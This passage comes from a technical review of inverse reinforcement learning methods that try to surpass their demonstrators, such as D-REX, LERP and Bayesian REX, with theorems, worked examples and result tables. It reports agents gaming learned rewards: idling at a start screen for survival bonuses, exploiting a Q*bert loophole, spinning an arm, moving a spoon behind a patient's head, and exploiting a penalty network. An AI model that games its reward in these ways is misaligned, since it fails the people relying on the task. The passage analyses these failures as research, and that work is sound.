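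Chen and colleagues measured S-shaped noise-performance curves, but these don't show whether real feature counts follow a straight line, because if $g$ is S-shaped, performance can fall in an S-shape while the counts move along a line. In a task with a single decision, the counts follow a line exactly, because the result is a mixture of the clone's action and a random one. In longer tasks, random actions also change which states come next, so the path can bend. If the middle run had 9 strides and 7 stumbles, the constraints would be $w_1>5w_2$ and $7w_1>w_2$, which together leave 30% of directions.

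Even on a curved path, there are fewer independent constraints than pairs. With three runs, the difference between the first and last is the sum of the two smaller differences, so the third constraint follows from the other two. Similarly, 20 noise levels form 190 pairs but give at most 19 independent constraints on the average counts. Individual runs scatter around these averages, but the scatter adds no information about the true reward because the labels come only from the noise levels.

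Brown and colleagues also compare adding noise to changing the environment, and cite a proof by Amin and Singh that a few demonstrations across suitably different environments can resolve the ambiguity. The comparison is loose because a noisy clone keeps choosing as before, whereas a demonstrator whose commands sometimes failed would adapt, perhaps by keeping further from a ledge, and so reveal something about the goal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by D-REX's first author, shows that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity. Its method therefore selects several environments whose constraints complement each other.

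Another option is to design the comparisons. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) constructs each pair of trajectories so that the evaluator's answer splits the set of remaining possible weights through the middle. With $n$ features, the number of questions grows in proportion to $n\log\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is larger when the user wants more precision. This guarantee requires being able to construct any comparison. D-REX can't do this, because its comparisons depend on how random actions change the clone's behaviour.

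### LERP's theorem

Huo and colleagues present a condition that doesn't assume a linear reward. As described earlier, LERP's demonstrator misjudges rewards, seeing $r(s,a)+b\xi$ instead of $r(s,a)$, where $\xi$ is a random error and $b$ its size. The resulting policy prefers actions with a high true value $Q^*$, and a larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. The theorem guarantees better-than-demonstrator performance if

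$$V^*(s)-V^{\mathcal D}(s)>\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\big[A_\sigma(s)-\lambda B(s)\big]}$$

Here $V^*$ is the optimal expected return, $V^{\mathcal D}$ the demonstrations' average return, $R_{max}$ the largest absolute reward and $d^*$ the distribution of states that the optimal policy visits. $A_\sigma$ and $B$ are positive quantities that depend on $Q^*$, and $\sigma$ is the width of the narrow bell curve that replaces the optimal policy's single choice of action.

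Huo and colleagues conclude, much as D-REX's theorem does, that surpassing the demonstrator is easier if the demonstrations are worse, the task is shorter or the learned reward is more accurate. They associate a more accurate reward with a large $\lambda$. Dropping the assumption of a linear reward is less of an advance than it sounds, because D-REX's theorem needs that assumption only for the feature-gap term, which can be removed.

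The new bound is also very demanding. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{max}=1$, the factor before the square root is about 28,000, while no shortfall can exceed 200. The square root must therefore be below about 0.007. The formula also seems incomplete. If $A_\sigma$ and $B$ are fixed, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the expression under the root negative, so the condition can apply only over a limited range of $\lambda$.

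The model's main omission is systematic error. It draws a new $\xi$ for every choice, independently of the state and action. If three actions have true values of 10, 9 and 5 and $\lambda=1$, the policy picks them 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time. The best action is the most likely one for every positive $\lambda$, so the model cannot describe someone who consistently picks the second-best. It also cannot describe a learner whose reward network always overvalues the same state.

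Huo and colleagues' treatment of long-term errors is hard to reconcile with this independence. They approximate the error in an action's long-term value as $b\xi/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times the error in a single reward when $\gamma=0.99$. That would be right if the same error recurred at every later step, but independent errors would partly cancel, and their discounted sum would typically be only about seven times as large as a single error.

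The theorem also doesn't show how to obtain a large $\lambda$, or that training on noisy runs with LERP's weighted ranking loss produces one.

### Declaring how far each demonstrator falls short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the ranking with a different kind of information. For each of several demonstrators, someone declares an upper limit $b_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$'s return falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward $r$ that is consistent with all these limits:

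$$\max_{d}\,r^Td-r^Td_k\le b_k\quad\text{for every }k$$

Here $d_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, normalized to sum to 1, and $d$ ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies. The rewards are non-negative and also sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards, and the true reward stays in the set as long as the declared limits are correct.

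The main guarantee concerns the truly optimal policy, with occupancy measure $d^*$. Under every remaining reward, it falls short of the best return by at most

$$\min_{(d,b)}\big(\|d-d^*\|_1+b\big)$$

where $(d,b)$ ranges over the demonstrators' occupancy measures and limits, and weighted averages of them. If some average of the demonstrators differs from $d^*$ by a total of 0.1 and has an average limit of 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.15. A second theorem doesn't require the demonstrators to be close to optimal, singly or on average. It requires them to cover enough different behaviour that any badly wrong reward violates at least one limit. To guarantee a shortfall of at most $\delta$, though, the limits that rule out those rewards have to be accurate to within $\delta$, and few people could judge a demonstrator that precisely.

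In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a version of maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

Neither theorem guarantees that the learner surpasses anyone. A constant reward satisfies every limit, and no policy has a shortfall under it. The researchers therefore choose the reward that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a poor baseline, such as a uniformly random policy. With one demonstrator and a random baseline, this is nearly what D-REX does when its constraints are all parallel, except that the declared limits also restrict the choice.

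The researchers also construct a case in which ranking fails. Three actions have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two rarely take it and otherwise take the second, and a fourth always takes the third. The ranking puts each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth but doesn't compare them with one another. If the learned rewards must add up to 1, the ranking loss is lowest when they are 0, 1 and 0, which wrongly makes the second action look best. The researchers apply this result to D-REX, but D-REX compares runs from every pair of noise levels, except for the close pairs it drops on robots. If the two middle demonstrators take the first action 5% of the time, ranking the first demonstrator above each of them moves the lowest loss to the true rewards. The example is therefore a good argument against incomplete rankings, but a weaker one against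 D-REX.

### Beating the demonstrator under every plausible reward

A learner can surpass the demonstrator without identifying the true reward if its behaviour is better than the demonstrator's under every reward that remains possible. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea for tasks with known costs. If a simulated spacecraft lands closer to its target than the demonstrator's did and rotates less, its total cost is lower whatever positive weights the demonstrator puts on the two. Checking this condition, unlike D-REX's, doesn't require knowing the true reward. But someone has to list all the relevant costs, and the learner has to do at least as well as the demonstrator on each.

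Suppose an engineer knows that the cheetah's strides are good and its stumbles are bad. Then a run with 14 strides and no stumbles must be better than the clone's run, which has 10 strides and 2 stumbles. The noise ranking adds nothing to this knowledge, because any positive weight on strides and negative weight on stumbles already satisfies $4w_1-3w_2>0$. The ranking alone can't guarantee even this improvement. Weights of −1 on strides and −1.5 on stumbles satisfy the constraint, but give the new run −14 and the clone −13. Given only the ranking, a run is certain to be better only if it differs from the clone's in exactly the direction (4, −3), such as one with 12 strides and an average of half a stumble.

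*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general principle as a game. The learner picks a policy $\pi$, and an opponent picks the reward from the possible set $\mathcal{R}$ that most favours the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$:

$$\nu=\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big(J(\pi_E|r)-J(\pi|r)\big)$$

If the learner can copy the demonstrator, $\nu$ is at most zero, and the learner does no worse than the demonstrator. If $\nu$ is negative, the learner surpasses the demonstrator under every reward in $\mathcal{R}$. As Shah and colleagues recount, Syed and Schapire gave such a guarantee in 2007 for linear rewards whose weights have known signs. A smaller $\mathcal{R}$ makes a negative $\nu$ more likely, so the number of distinct constraints matters.

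These results assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's behaviour well, which can take a lot of data. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies how many demonstrations a learner with a known, finite list of possible rewards needs to come within a small margin $\alpha$ of the demonstrator's performance. The number grows as $1/\alpha$ if the demonstrator is optimal, but it can grow as $1/\alpha^2$ if the demonstrator is arbitrary and the learner gives a single answer.

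Their example has two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the right one slightly more than half the time. If the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, a learner that adopts the more common answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to be 95% sure of choosing correctly. If it does, it is right every time and far surpasses the demonstrator. A method like D-REX can't reduce the number of demonstrations needed by generating more noisy runs, because the runs all come from the same clone and add no evidence about which answer the demonstrator prefers.

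## How a reward learned from noise can mislead

Suppose the cheetah's demonstrator makes one unit of progress and one unit of rear-foot dragging per run. Random torques disrupt both equally, so at noise level $\eta$ the clone's progress and dragging are each $1-\eta$. The true return is progress minus half the dragging, which is 0.5 for the demonstrator and $0.5(1-\eta)$ for the noisy clone. More noise always lowers the true return, so every label in D-REX's ranking is correct.

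In every pair, the better run has exactly as much extra dragging as extra progress. So if both weights start at zero, each training step raises them equally, and the simplest reward that fits gives both a weight of 1. The table applies this reward to the demonstrator and to two policies that reinforcement learning might find.

| Behaviour | Progress | Dragging | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
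| Demonstrator | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Light dragger | 2 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Heavy dragger | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 4 |

Optimising the learned reward leads to the heavy dragger, which is worse than the demonstrator and even worse than random behaviour, whose true return here is zero.

The true weights, 1 and −0.5, fit the ranking too. Every noisy pair imposes the same constraint, that the two weights have a positive sum, so more noise levels would not help. Only 37% of the weight directions that satisfy this constraint give the light dragger a higher return than the heavy one. Making the habit more harmful would not expose it either, as long as a unit of dragging reduces the true reward by less than a unit of progress adds. A correct ranking shows only that the demonstrator's behaviour, taken as a whole, beats random behaviour. Noise can separate what a demonstrator does regularly from what random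 torques produce, but it cannot separate habits from goals, because both produce regular behaviour.

### Are the demonstrator's errors random?

One reply is that many errors are occasional rather than habitual. A demonstrator who occasionally stumbles will stumble more under noise, so the learned reward will penalise stumbling.

For a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, this reply is easy to make exact. If a policy makes a particular wrong move in some state with probability $q$, noise changes that probability to

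$$(1-\eta)\,q+\frac{\eta}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Noise makes an error more common if its original probability $q$ is below $1/|\mathcal{A}|$ and less common if $q$ is above it. With four actions, the threshold is 25%. An error with a probability of 10% becomes more common with noise, so it lowers a run's learned reward. An error with a probability of 40% becomes less common, so it raises the learned reward, even though the policy avoids it most of the time.

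Cloning changes these probabilities before D-REX adds any noise. On Atari, the clone always takes its most probable action, so an error the demonstrator makes 40% of the time disappears if the right move has the other 60%, while an error made 60% of the time becomes permanent. For the robots, Brown and colleagues trained the clone to minimise squared error, which pulls its output towards the demonstrator's average torque. If the demonstrator applies a torque of 0.5 on seven strides and −0.5 on three, a clone that can't tell those strides apart applies 0.2 every time, replacing an occasional error with a smaller one on every stride.

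So the reply holds for rare errors in games with few actions, and less well elsewhere. D-REX's success on eight of nine tasks suggests that its demonstrators' habits did little harm. But those demonstrators were partly trained programs, and nobody measured how consistent their errors were. D-REX may have more difficulty with a person who learned a poor technique years ago.

### Rewards for staying alive

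The failures in D-REX's own experiments mostly involve time. A constant added to the reward in every state cancels out when two snippets of equal length are compared. D-REX's Atari snippets vary in length, but a small constant still raises the ranking loss only slightly. During reinforcement learning, however, an agent can receive that constant at every step it stays alive.

Agents came to sit at the start screen because random actions soon start a game, so the noisy runs contained little waiting and the network never learned that waiting was bad. The sigmoid that D-REX applies to Atari rewards worsens the problem by making every reward positive. A raw reward of −3, for example, becomes 0.047 instead of a penalty. Over 100,000 steps of waiting, that adds up to about 4,700, whereas 3,000 steps of good play at 0.95 each total 2,850. Discounting weakens the effect. With $\gamma=0.99$, waiting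 is worth only about 5 and playing about 95. Brown and colleagues supplied the missing comparison by adding do-nothing runs ranked last, but this fix required someone to notice the failure first.

D-REX's high score in Q\*bert is poor evidence that it had inferred the demonstrator's aim. A baseline reward of +1 per step, which contains no information about the demonstrator, was enough to reach about three quarters of that score, though it earned nothing in Enduro. D-REX's Q\*bert score also came from a loophole. The game's scoring is partly at fault, since an agent that finds the loophole does maximise points, whether or not the demonstrator was trying to do that. When Brown and colleagues mapped which parts of the Q\*bert screen affected the learned reward, they found that the network responded to various stairs, with no pattern they could interpret.

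Pong is harder to explain. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so a 21–0 win and a 21–0 defeat take the same number of points, and the longest games tend to be close ones. A reward for lasting longer would favour a close game over a clear win. That fits the +1 agent's score of −5.3, but D-REX averaged −20.6 in the tests by Huo and colleagues, slightly below random play at −20.2. D-REX's reward network in the original study had no obvious fault. It responded to the ball and paddles, though also to marks outside the playing field, and it predicted the lowest reward for a frame in which the ball returned to play after the opponent had scored. Brown and colleagues do not explain the failure.

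Among the robots, the same shortcut works for Hopper when its runs end with a fall. Suppose three invented runs last 100, 400 and 1,000 steps and have true returns of 200, 900 and 2,800. If every step earns the same positive reward, the total reward for each run has a correlation of 0.998 with the true return. But a constant reward gives the same total to a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps and one that hops quickly for 1,000 steps, and a learner needs to distinguish the two once it has stopped falling over.

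### What reward correlation proves

Researchers usually support a learned reward by showing that it correlates with the true reward. Huo and colleagues measured this correlation on runs from an agent that outperformed the demonstrator, which directly tests extrapolation. The table lists those correlations alongside the ratio of the final policy's return to the clone's.

| Task | D-REX correlation | D-REX return ÷ clone's | LERP correlation | LERP return ÷ clone's |
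|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.791 | 2.3 | 0.899 | 2.8 |
| Hopper | −0.909 | 1.6 | −0.624 | 2.9 |
| Ant | 0.952 | 0.6 | 0.963 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | −0.069 | 6.4 | −0.122 | 7.9 |
| Humanoid | 0.877 | 2.2 | 0.964 | 3.1 |

On Hopper, both learned rewards tended to give better runs lower scores, yet both policies easily beat the clone. They probably beat the demonstrations too, since a clone usually performs about as well as its demonstrator. On Ant, the correlations were above 0.95, but both policies did worse than the clone. In this small set of tasks, the correlation doesn't predict which policies will succeed.

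The Hopper rewards also looked excellent on familiar behaviour. D-REX's correlation was 0.987 on the noisy training runs and 0.991 on the original demonstrations, but −0.909 on the better agent's runs. Someone who checked only the first two figures would have expected the reward to extrapolate well.

Two things might explain how a reward with a correlation of −0.909 produced a good policy. The test runs all came from one agent trained on the true reward, and they may have differed in ways that matter little to a policy that uses a different gait. Staying upright could also account for much of the improvement. Both explanations are guesses, because Huo and colleagues don't investigate this.

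A high correlation has come with a poor policy on HalfCheetah as well as Ant. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, the hand-picked exponential curve produced three HalfCheetah rewards with correlations of 0.980, 0.983 and 0.987, and the policies trained on them earned 3,034, −397 and 3,500 respectively. Part of this variation comes from the instability of reinforcement learning, which can fail even with a good reward.

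A correlation thus describes a reward only on the runs used to measure it, and the final policy produces new ones. Most of the robot results for D-REX, SSRR and LERP also come from tasks that reward running faster, the easy kind of extrapolation that Cui and colleagues caution about.

### High accuracy, wrong goal

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested tasks with less obvious goals. *Causal confusion* means that a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data without causing it. D-REX's first author also co-wrote this study.

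The researchers gave the learner much better data than D-REX has. They started from an expert trained on the true reward and added noise at six levels from 0 to 1. They labelled each pair of runs by true return instead of noise level, so the labels were always right. The largest training set had 52,326 pairs. To rule out simple overfitting, they tested each learned reward on 1,770 new pairs of the same kind. They also compared the policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward. If the first policy gets the higher return under the learned reward, reinforcement learning has worked and the reward is at fault.

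| Task | Correct on test pairs | Policy trained on | Learned return | True return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

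In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. The learned reward led the arm to fold up and spin very fast. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training runs, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This had little effect within the training data, but spinning pushes the speed far beyond the range of that data, and the speed term then outweighs the rest of the reward.

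In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth, nearly always from the front. The network learned to reduce the signed distance to the mouth instead of the absolute distance. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth has a signed distance of 10, and a spoon 10 cm behind it has a signed distance of −10. The two measures are equal in front of the mouth, but past it the signed distance keeps falling while the absolute distance rises, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

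The expert had been trained on the true reward, so a demonstrator's bad habits don't explain these failures. They aren't specific to noise either, since on Reacher, ranked runs from successive stages of an agent's training gave similar or worse results. The failures arise because rankings of ordinary behaviour leave much of the reward undetermined, and optimisation pushes the agent towards behaviour the rankings don't cover.

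### What made the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues removed input features that had no effect on the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds. In Reacher, the more of these they left in, the worse the policy did. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, since the true reward there depends partly on the signed distance.

Hiding relevant features did even more damage. When the reward network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so this information was essential for learning the reward but not for performing the task.

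A small share of wrong labels also made the final policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. These labels came from one simulated user that sometimes preferred the worse run, mostly when the two were close, and mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. A ranking loss can put the runs in the right order despite many wrong labels, but this result suggests that the right order is not enough to produce a good policy. D-REX's labels probably contain more errors than this, at least for neighbouring noise levels.

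More data and larger networks did not reliably fix the problem. In Reacher, increasing the data from 7,140 to 52,326 pairs raised test accuracy slightly but lowered the true return from −11.9 to −42.7. In one comparison of the researchers' models, a reward with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

They also tried two remedies for covariate shift. The first subtracted a penalty from the reward when a separate network estimated that the policy had moved away from the reward's training data. The policy learned to exploit that network as well, and performance got worse. The second added runs from the current policy to the training set, with correct labels, and retrained the reward and policy for 50 rounds. The policies remained poor even though test error stayed very low. Both experiments were preliminary, and the penalty network was not updated during training.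 Still, the second result is discouraging for a version of D-REX that keeps ranking its new policy's runs, since it would have only noise levels as labels instead of correct ones.

HalfCheetah was the exception. With 780 pairs, the learned reward wrongly scored the policy trained on it above the expert. With 52,326 pairs, it correctly scored the expert higher, at 816 to 191, so that policy's low true return came from a failure of reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues attribute the exception to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a number the network receives directly. HalfCheetah, the best-known test for surpassing a demonstrator, is therefore also one of the tasks least prone to causal confusion.

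### Later work on misleading features

Researchers have since found the same confusion in other settings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game whose coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin, and the two goals look the same in every run of the ordinary game. According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), limited preference data for language models cannot separate the true reward from wrong alternatives. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats an answer's length and style as features that can be mistaken for the true reward. Its reward model is meant to filter them out, so that changing only these features does not change the score.

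*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) is one of two recent remedies that collect a different kind of label. It asks people to add a short reason for their choice, because a comparison carries at most one bit of information. During training, tying the learned reward to the features mentioned in these reasons significantly reduced causal confusion. D-REX has no equivalent, because its labels are based only on which run had more noise.

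*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses ties, which are pairs of equally good answers, and picks those with the most influence on a model's reliance on misleading features. The foot-dragging example shows why a tie can be so informative. Suppose a person judges the demonstrator's run, with 1 unit of progress and 1 of dragging, to be exactly as good as a slower run with 0.5 units of progress and no dragging. Then

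$$w_1+w_2=0.5\,w_1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_2=-0.5\,w_1$$

This one judgment and the noise ranking together determine the true weights up to scale. D-REX also treats runs at the same noise level as equal, but those ties add no information about the weights because the runs have the same average progress and dragging.

### Keeping many rewards instead of one

If many rewards fit the data, a learner can keep a large sample of them and check whether a policy scores similarly under them. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called Bayesian REX.

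It first trains a network to describe each Atari screen with 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. The training tasks include predicting the next state, the action between two states and the time between them, as well as the ranking. The network then stays fixed, and the reward is $w^T\phi(s)$. Given ranked runs with total features $\Phi_i$ and $\Phi_j$, the probability of a weight vector is

$$P(w\,|\,\text{rankings})\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{\tau_j\succ\tau_i}\frac{e^{\beta w^T\Phi_j}}{e^{\beta w^T\Phi_i}+e^{\beta w^T\Phi_j}}$$

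where $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing any rankings and $\beta$ expresses confidence in the labels. To sample from this distribution, the algorithm repeatedly makes a small random change to $w$. It keeps a change that makes the formula larger. If a change halves the value, it keeps it half the time. Over many steps, the algorithm visits each weight vector about as often as its probability warrants. Because the features stay fixed, 100,000 samples take about five minutes on a laptop.

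Evaluating a policy also takes little computation. The algorithm averages the policy's features over some runs to get $\Phi_\pi$, and each sampled $w$ gives a return $w^T\Phi_\pi$. The researchers report the average of these returns and their 5th percentile, a pessimistic estimate because 95% of the returns are higher.

In the foot-dragging example, suppose all weight vectors have length 1 and every direction consistent with the noise ranking is equally likely.

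| Behaviour | True return | Average learned return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Light dragger | 1.75 | 1.13 | −0.77 |
| Heavy dragger | −0.5 | 1.80 | −0.95 |

The heavy dragger still scores best on average, but its 5th-percentile score is low enough to serve as a warning. The 5th-percentile score is similarly low for the light dragger, which is the policy the learner ought to find. Rewards disagree when the data don't settle which of them is right, and they will disagree to some extent about any policy that differs much from the demonstrator.

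### False alarms and missed failures

Both kinds of mistake occurred in Atari games. Brown and colleagues trained Bayesian REX on 12 demonstrations ranked by true score, and policies trained on its rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games they tried. They then evaluated agents of known quality alongside a policy that does nothing, which in some games survives until the emulator stops it after about 100,000 steps.

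| Game | Policy | True score | Average learned return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best test agent | 2,586.7 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | Best test agent | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout | Bayesian REX's own | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Seaquest | Best test agent | 887.6 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

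In Beam Rider, the method detected the idle policy as intended, because the policy's 5th percentile was very low despite its higher average. In Breakout, however, an excellent policy got the lowest estimate. The best demonstration had scored only 32 and never reached the top rows of bricks, so the rankings could not rule out rewards in which only the lower rows count.

Seaquest is the most worrying case because the sampled rewards agreed with each other and were wrong. The best agent and the idle policy both had an average learned return of 0.025 per step, which suggests that the average reward did little more than count steps and that it ordered the test agents well because of how long they survived. These rewards had no sigmoid, so the sigmoid can't be the only cause of survival bonuses.

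A few extra labels corrected both errors. In Breakout, the researchers added one run from the idle policy, ranked last, and one from the excellent policy, ranked first. The 5th percentile became −13.5 for the idle policy and 289.1 for the excellent one. In Seaquest, adding one idle run of 3,000 steps lowered the idle policy's average to −321.7.

Bayesian REX can also overestimate a policy trained on its own learned reward. Over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, such a policy scored 649, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 2,135. Yet Bayesian REX's estimates for its own policy had a higher average (68.1 against 36.7) and a higher 5th percentile. Tien and colleagues used this pattern to identify a wrong reward.

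Methods that measure disagreement with less computation were no more dependable. Five separately trained T-REX networks gave the idle policies low scores, but in Seaquest they ranked the weakest test agent above the three better ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to produce varying predictions, failed to detect the idle policy in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest.

Bayesian REX could take its rankings from D-REX's noise levels, though the researchers did not try this in the Atari tests. In small grid worlds, they ranked optimal demonstrations above uniformly random runs, which amounts to a single level of noise. With 30 demonstrations, the resulting policies fell 0.034 short of the best return on average, compared with 0.006 for policies learned from 30 properly ranked suboptimal demonstrations.

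### Checks that need no true reward

Accuracy on held-out noisy runs is a poor safeguard against a misleading reward, since the rewards that failed in the study by Tien and colleagues were 93% to 98% accurate. The following checks are more informative for someone using D-REX on a new task.

1. Divide the learned return of each run by its length, or cut all runs to the same length. One of the Bayesian REX researchers played Space Invaders in several deliberately different ways. The method rated a run spent hiding from the aliens above one spent shooting only two columns of them, because hiding lasted longer. Over the first 600 steps of each run, it put the three highest-scoring runs in the top three places.
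2. Score some behaviour that nobody wants, such as doing nothing, spinning or repeating one action. Anything that beats the clone belongs at the bottom of the ranking, and the reward needs retraining. This finds only the failures that someone thinks of.
3. Train another policy on +1 per step. If it behaves much like the final policy, the learned reward has added little.
4. Plot measurable features of the clone's behaviour against the noise level. Those that decline are likely to earn credit, so someone who knows the task should look through them for habits. A feature that always declines in step with the goal needs a new comparison in which the two come apart.
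5. Train several rewards and compare them on the final policy's runs, not on the noisy ones. Disagreement is a reason to collect more labels. Agreement proves less, as Seaquest shows.
6. Train a classifier to tell the final policy's states from those in the reward's training data. Tien and colleagues used one to estimate the distance between the two, which was 4.7 in the feeding task and 45.7 when they hid the food. A policy that surpasses its demonstrator has to leave familiar states to some extent, so a large distance is a reason to look closer and not a verdict.
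7. Watch the final policy beside the clone. A spinning arm or a spoon behind someone's head is obvious within seconds, and a person who can't write down the true reward can usually still say which of two runs is better. This brings back the human judgment that D-REX was designed to avoid, but in small amounts: Bayesian REX needed two extra ranked runs in Breakout and one in Seaquest.

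## Methods that surpass the demonstrator on other assumptions

A recording alone doesn't show whether a dragging rear foot is a mistake or part of the goal, so a method that tries to surpass its demonstrator needs an outside assumption. T-REX relies on someone's ranking of the demonstrations, methods that keep a set of feasible rewards rely on someone's estimate of how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and D-REX assumes that noisier behaviour is worse.

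Other methods assume that unfamiliar situations are worth reaching, that some demonstrators are better than others, or that people's intended actions are better than their actual ones. These methods need neither rankings nor added noise.

### Rewarding the unfamiliar

Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020), in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*, used curiosity. They trained a network on the demonstration to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then rewarded a new policy wherever the prediction was wrong:

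$$r_t=\lambda\,\|\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\|^2$$

Here $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the predicted state, $s_{t+1}$ is the actual state and $\lambda$ is a scale factor. The reward is zero when the prediction is correct. If the network predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the actual state is (0.8, 0.1), the reward with $\lambda=1$ is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

GIRIL's network predicts best what it saw in training, so a policy receives the least reward for repeating the demonstration and more for reaching situations the demonstration didn't show. This can encourage progress in many games, because a player sees new things mainly by getting further.

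The demonstrations came from partly trained programs, and each recording stopped when the program lost its first life. GIRIL beat the program's average score over a full game in all six Atari games. In Q\*bert it scored 42,706 against the program's 13,442, while in Kung Fu Master it was ahead by only 0.2%. On two pendulum-balancing tasks it scored slightly below the demonstration, though one of those demonstrations had earned 1,000 points in 1,000 steps, which left little room for improvement.

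Yu and colleagues credit part of GIRIL's success to randomness in the reward. A second network estimates which action led from one state to the next, and the full method blends this estimate with the real action, so the reward varies a little each time. But the scores above come from the setting without blending, so most of the success seems to come from plain prediction error. Giving the estimate a weight of 0.1% raised the score in Space Invaders by 12% but cut it in Seaquest from 2,022 to 526, far below the player's 1,899.

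### Curiosity combined with imitation

A curious policy may wander off in directions that have nothing to do with the task. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, tried to prevent this by bringing imitation back. Their method, ILDE, adds up three rewards:

- an imitation reward from a variant of GAIL, which is high where the behaviour looks like the demonstrator's;
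- GIRIL's curiosity reward, which is high where the behaviour leads to something the demonstration didn't contain;
- a novelty bonus, $\log(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance from the current state to one of its nearest neighbours among the learner's own recent states.

The last two are the "double exploration" in the method's full name. One leads the learner away from the demonstrator's states, and the other leads it away from its own.

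In theory, ILDE looks for the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi\max_r\big(J(\pi_E|r)-J(\pi|r)-\lambda\,C(\pi)\big)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $C(\pi)$ is the total curiosity reward that $\pi$ can expect. Without the last term, a perfect copy of the demonstrator would be a solution. With it, the best policy generally differs from the demonstrator's. Zhao and colleagues prove that a theoretical version of ILDE approaches this best policy. That the policy also beats the demonstrator on the true reward is something they only conjecture.

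The experiments used data from only a tenth of one life per game, which is about 12 steps in Star Gunner. The table gives average scores over ten training runs for ILDE and for versions that each lack one of the three rewards.

| Game | Demonstrator | ILDE | No imitation | No curiosity | No novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 11,453 | 11,453 | 3,233 | 8,521 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 64,498 | 60,931 | 143 | 78,513 |
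| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 59,109 | 43,708 | 5,412 | 18,179 |
| Q*bert | 6,246 | 70,566 | 54,169 | 10,849 | 26,900 |
| Krull | 6,520 | 23,716 | 27,495 | 857 | 16,715 |
| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 25,361 | 16,526 | 764 | 478 |
| Average multiple of the demonstrator's score | 1 | 5.33 | 4.71 | 0.64 | 3.50 |

ILDE beat the demonstrator in all six games, scoring 5.33 times as much on average. With the same data, GIRIL averaged 4.87 times the demonstrator's score but fell below the demonstrator in Star Gunner. ILDE's lead in Star Gunner is much smaller than the standard deviation of its score there, 38,557. In Q\*bert, ILDE scored 11.3 times as much as the demonstrator, and without that game its average is about 4.1.

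Removing the imitation reward left the average for Beam Rider unchanged and raised the one for Krull. The full method does not lead this version by more than 1.5 standard errors in any game. Removing curiosity, however, brought the average below the demonstrator's.

Zhao and colleagues also damaged the Beam Rider demonstrations on purpose, replacing some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones.

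| Share of random actions | 0 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILDE's score | 11,453 | 12,353 | 8,893 | 9,935 | 9,728 | 10,735 |

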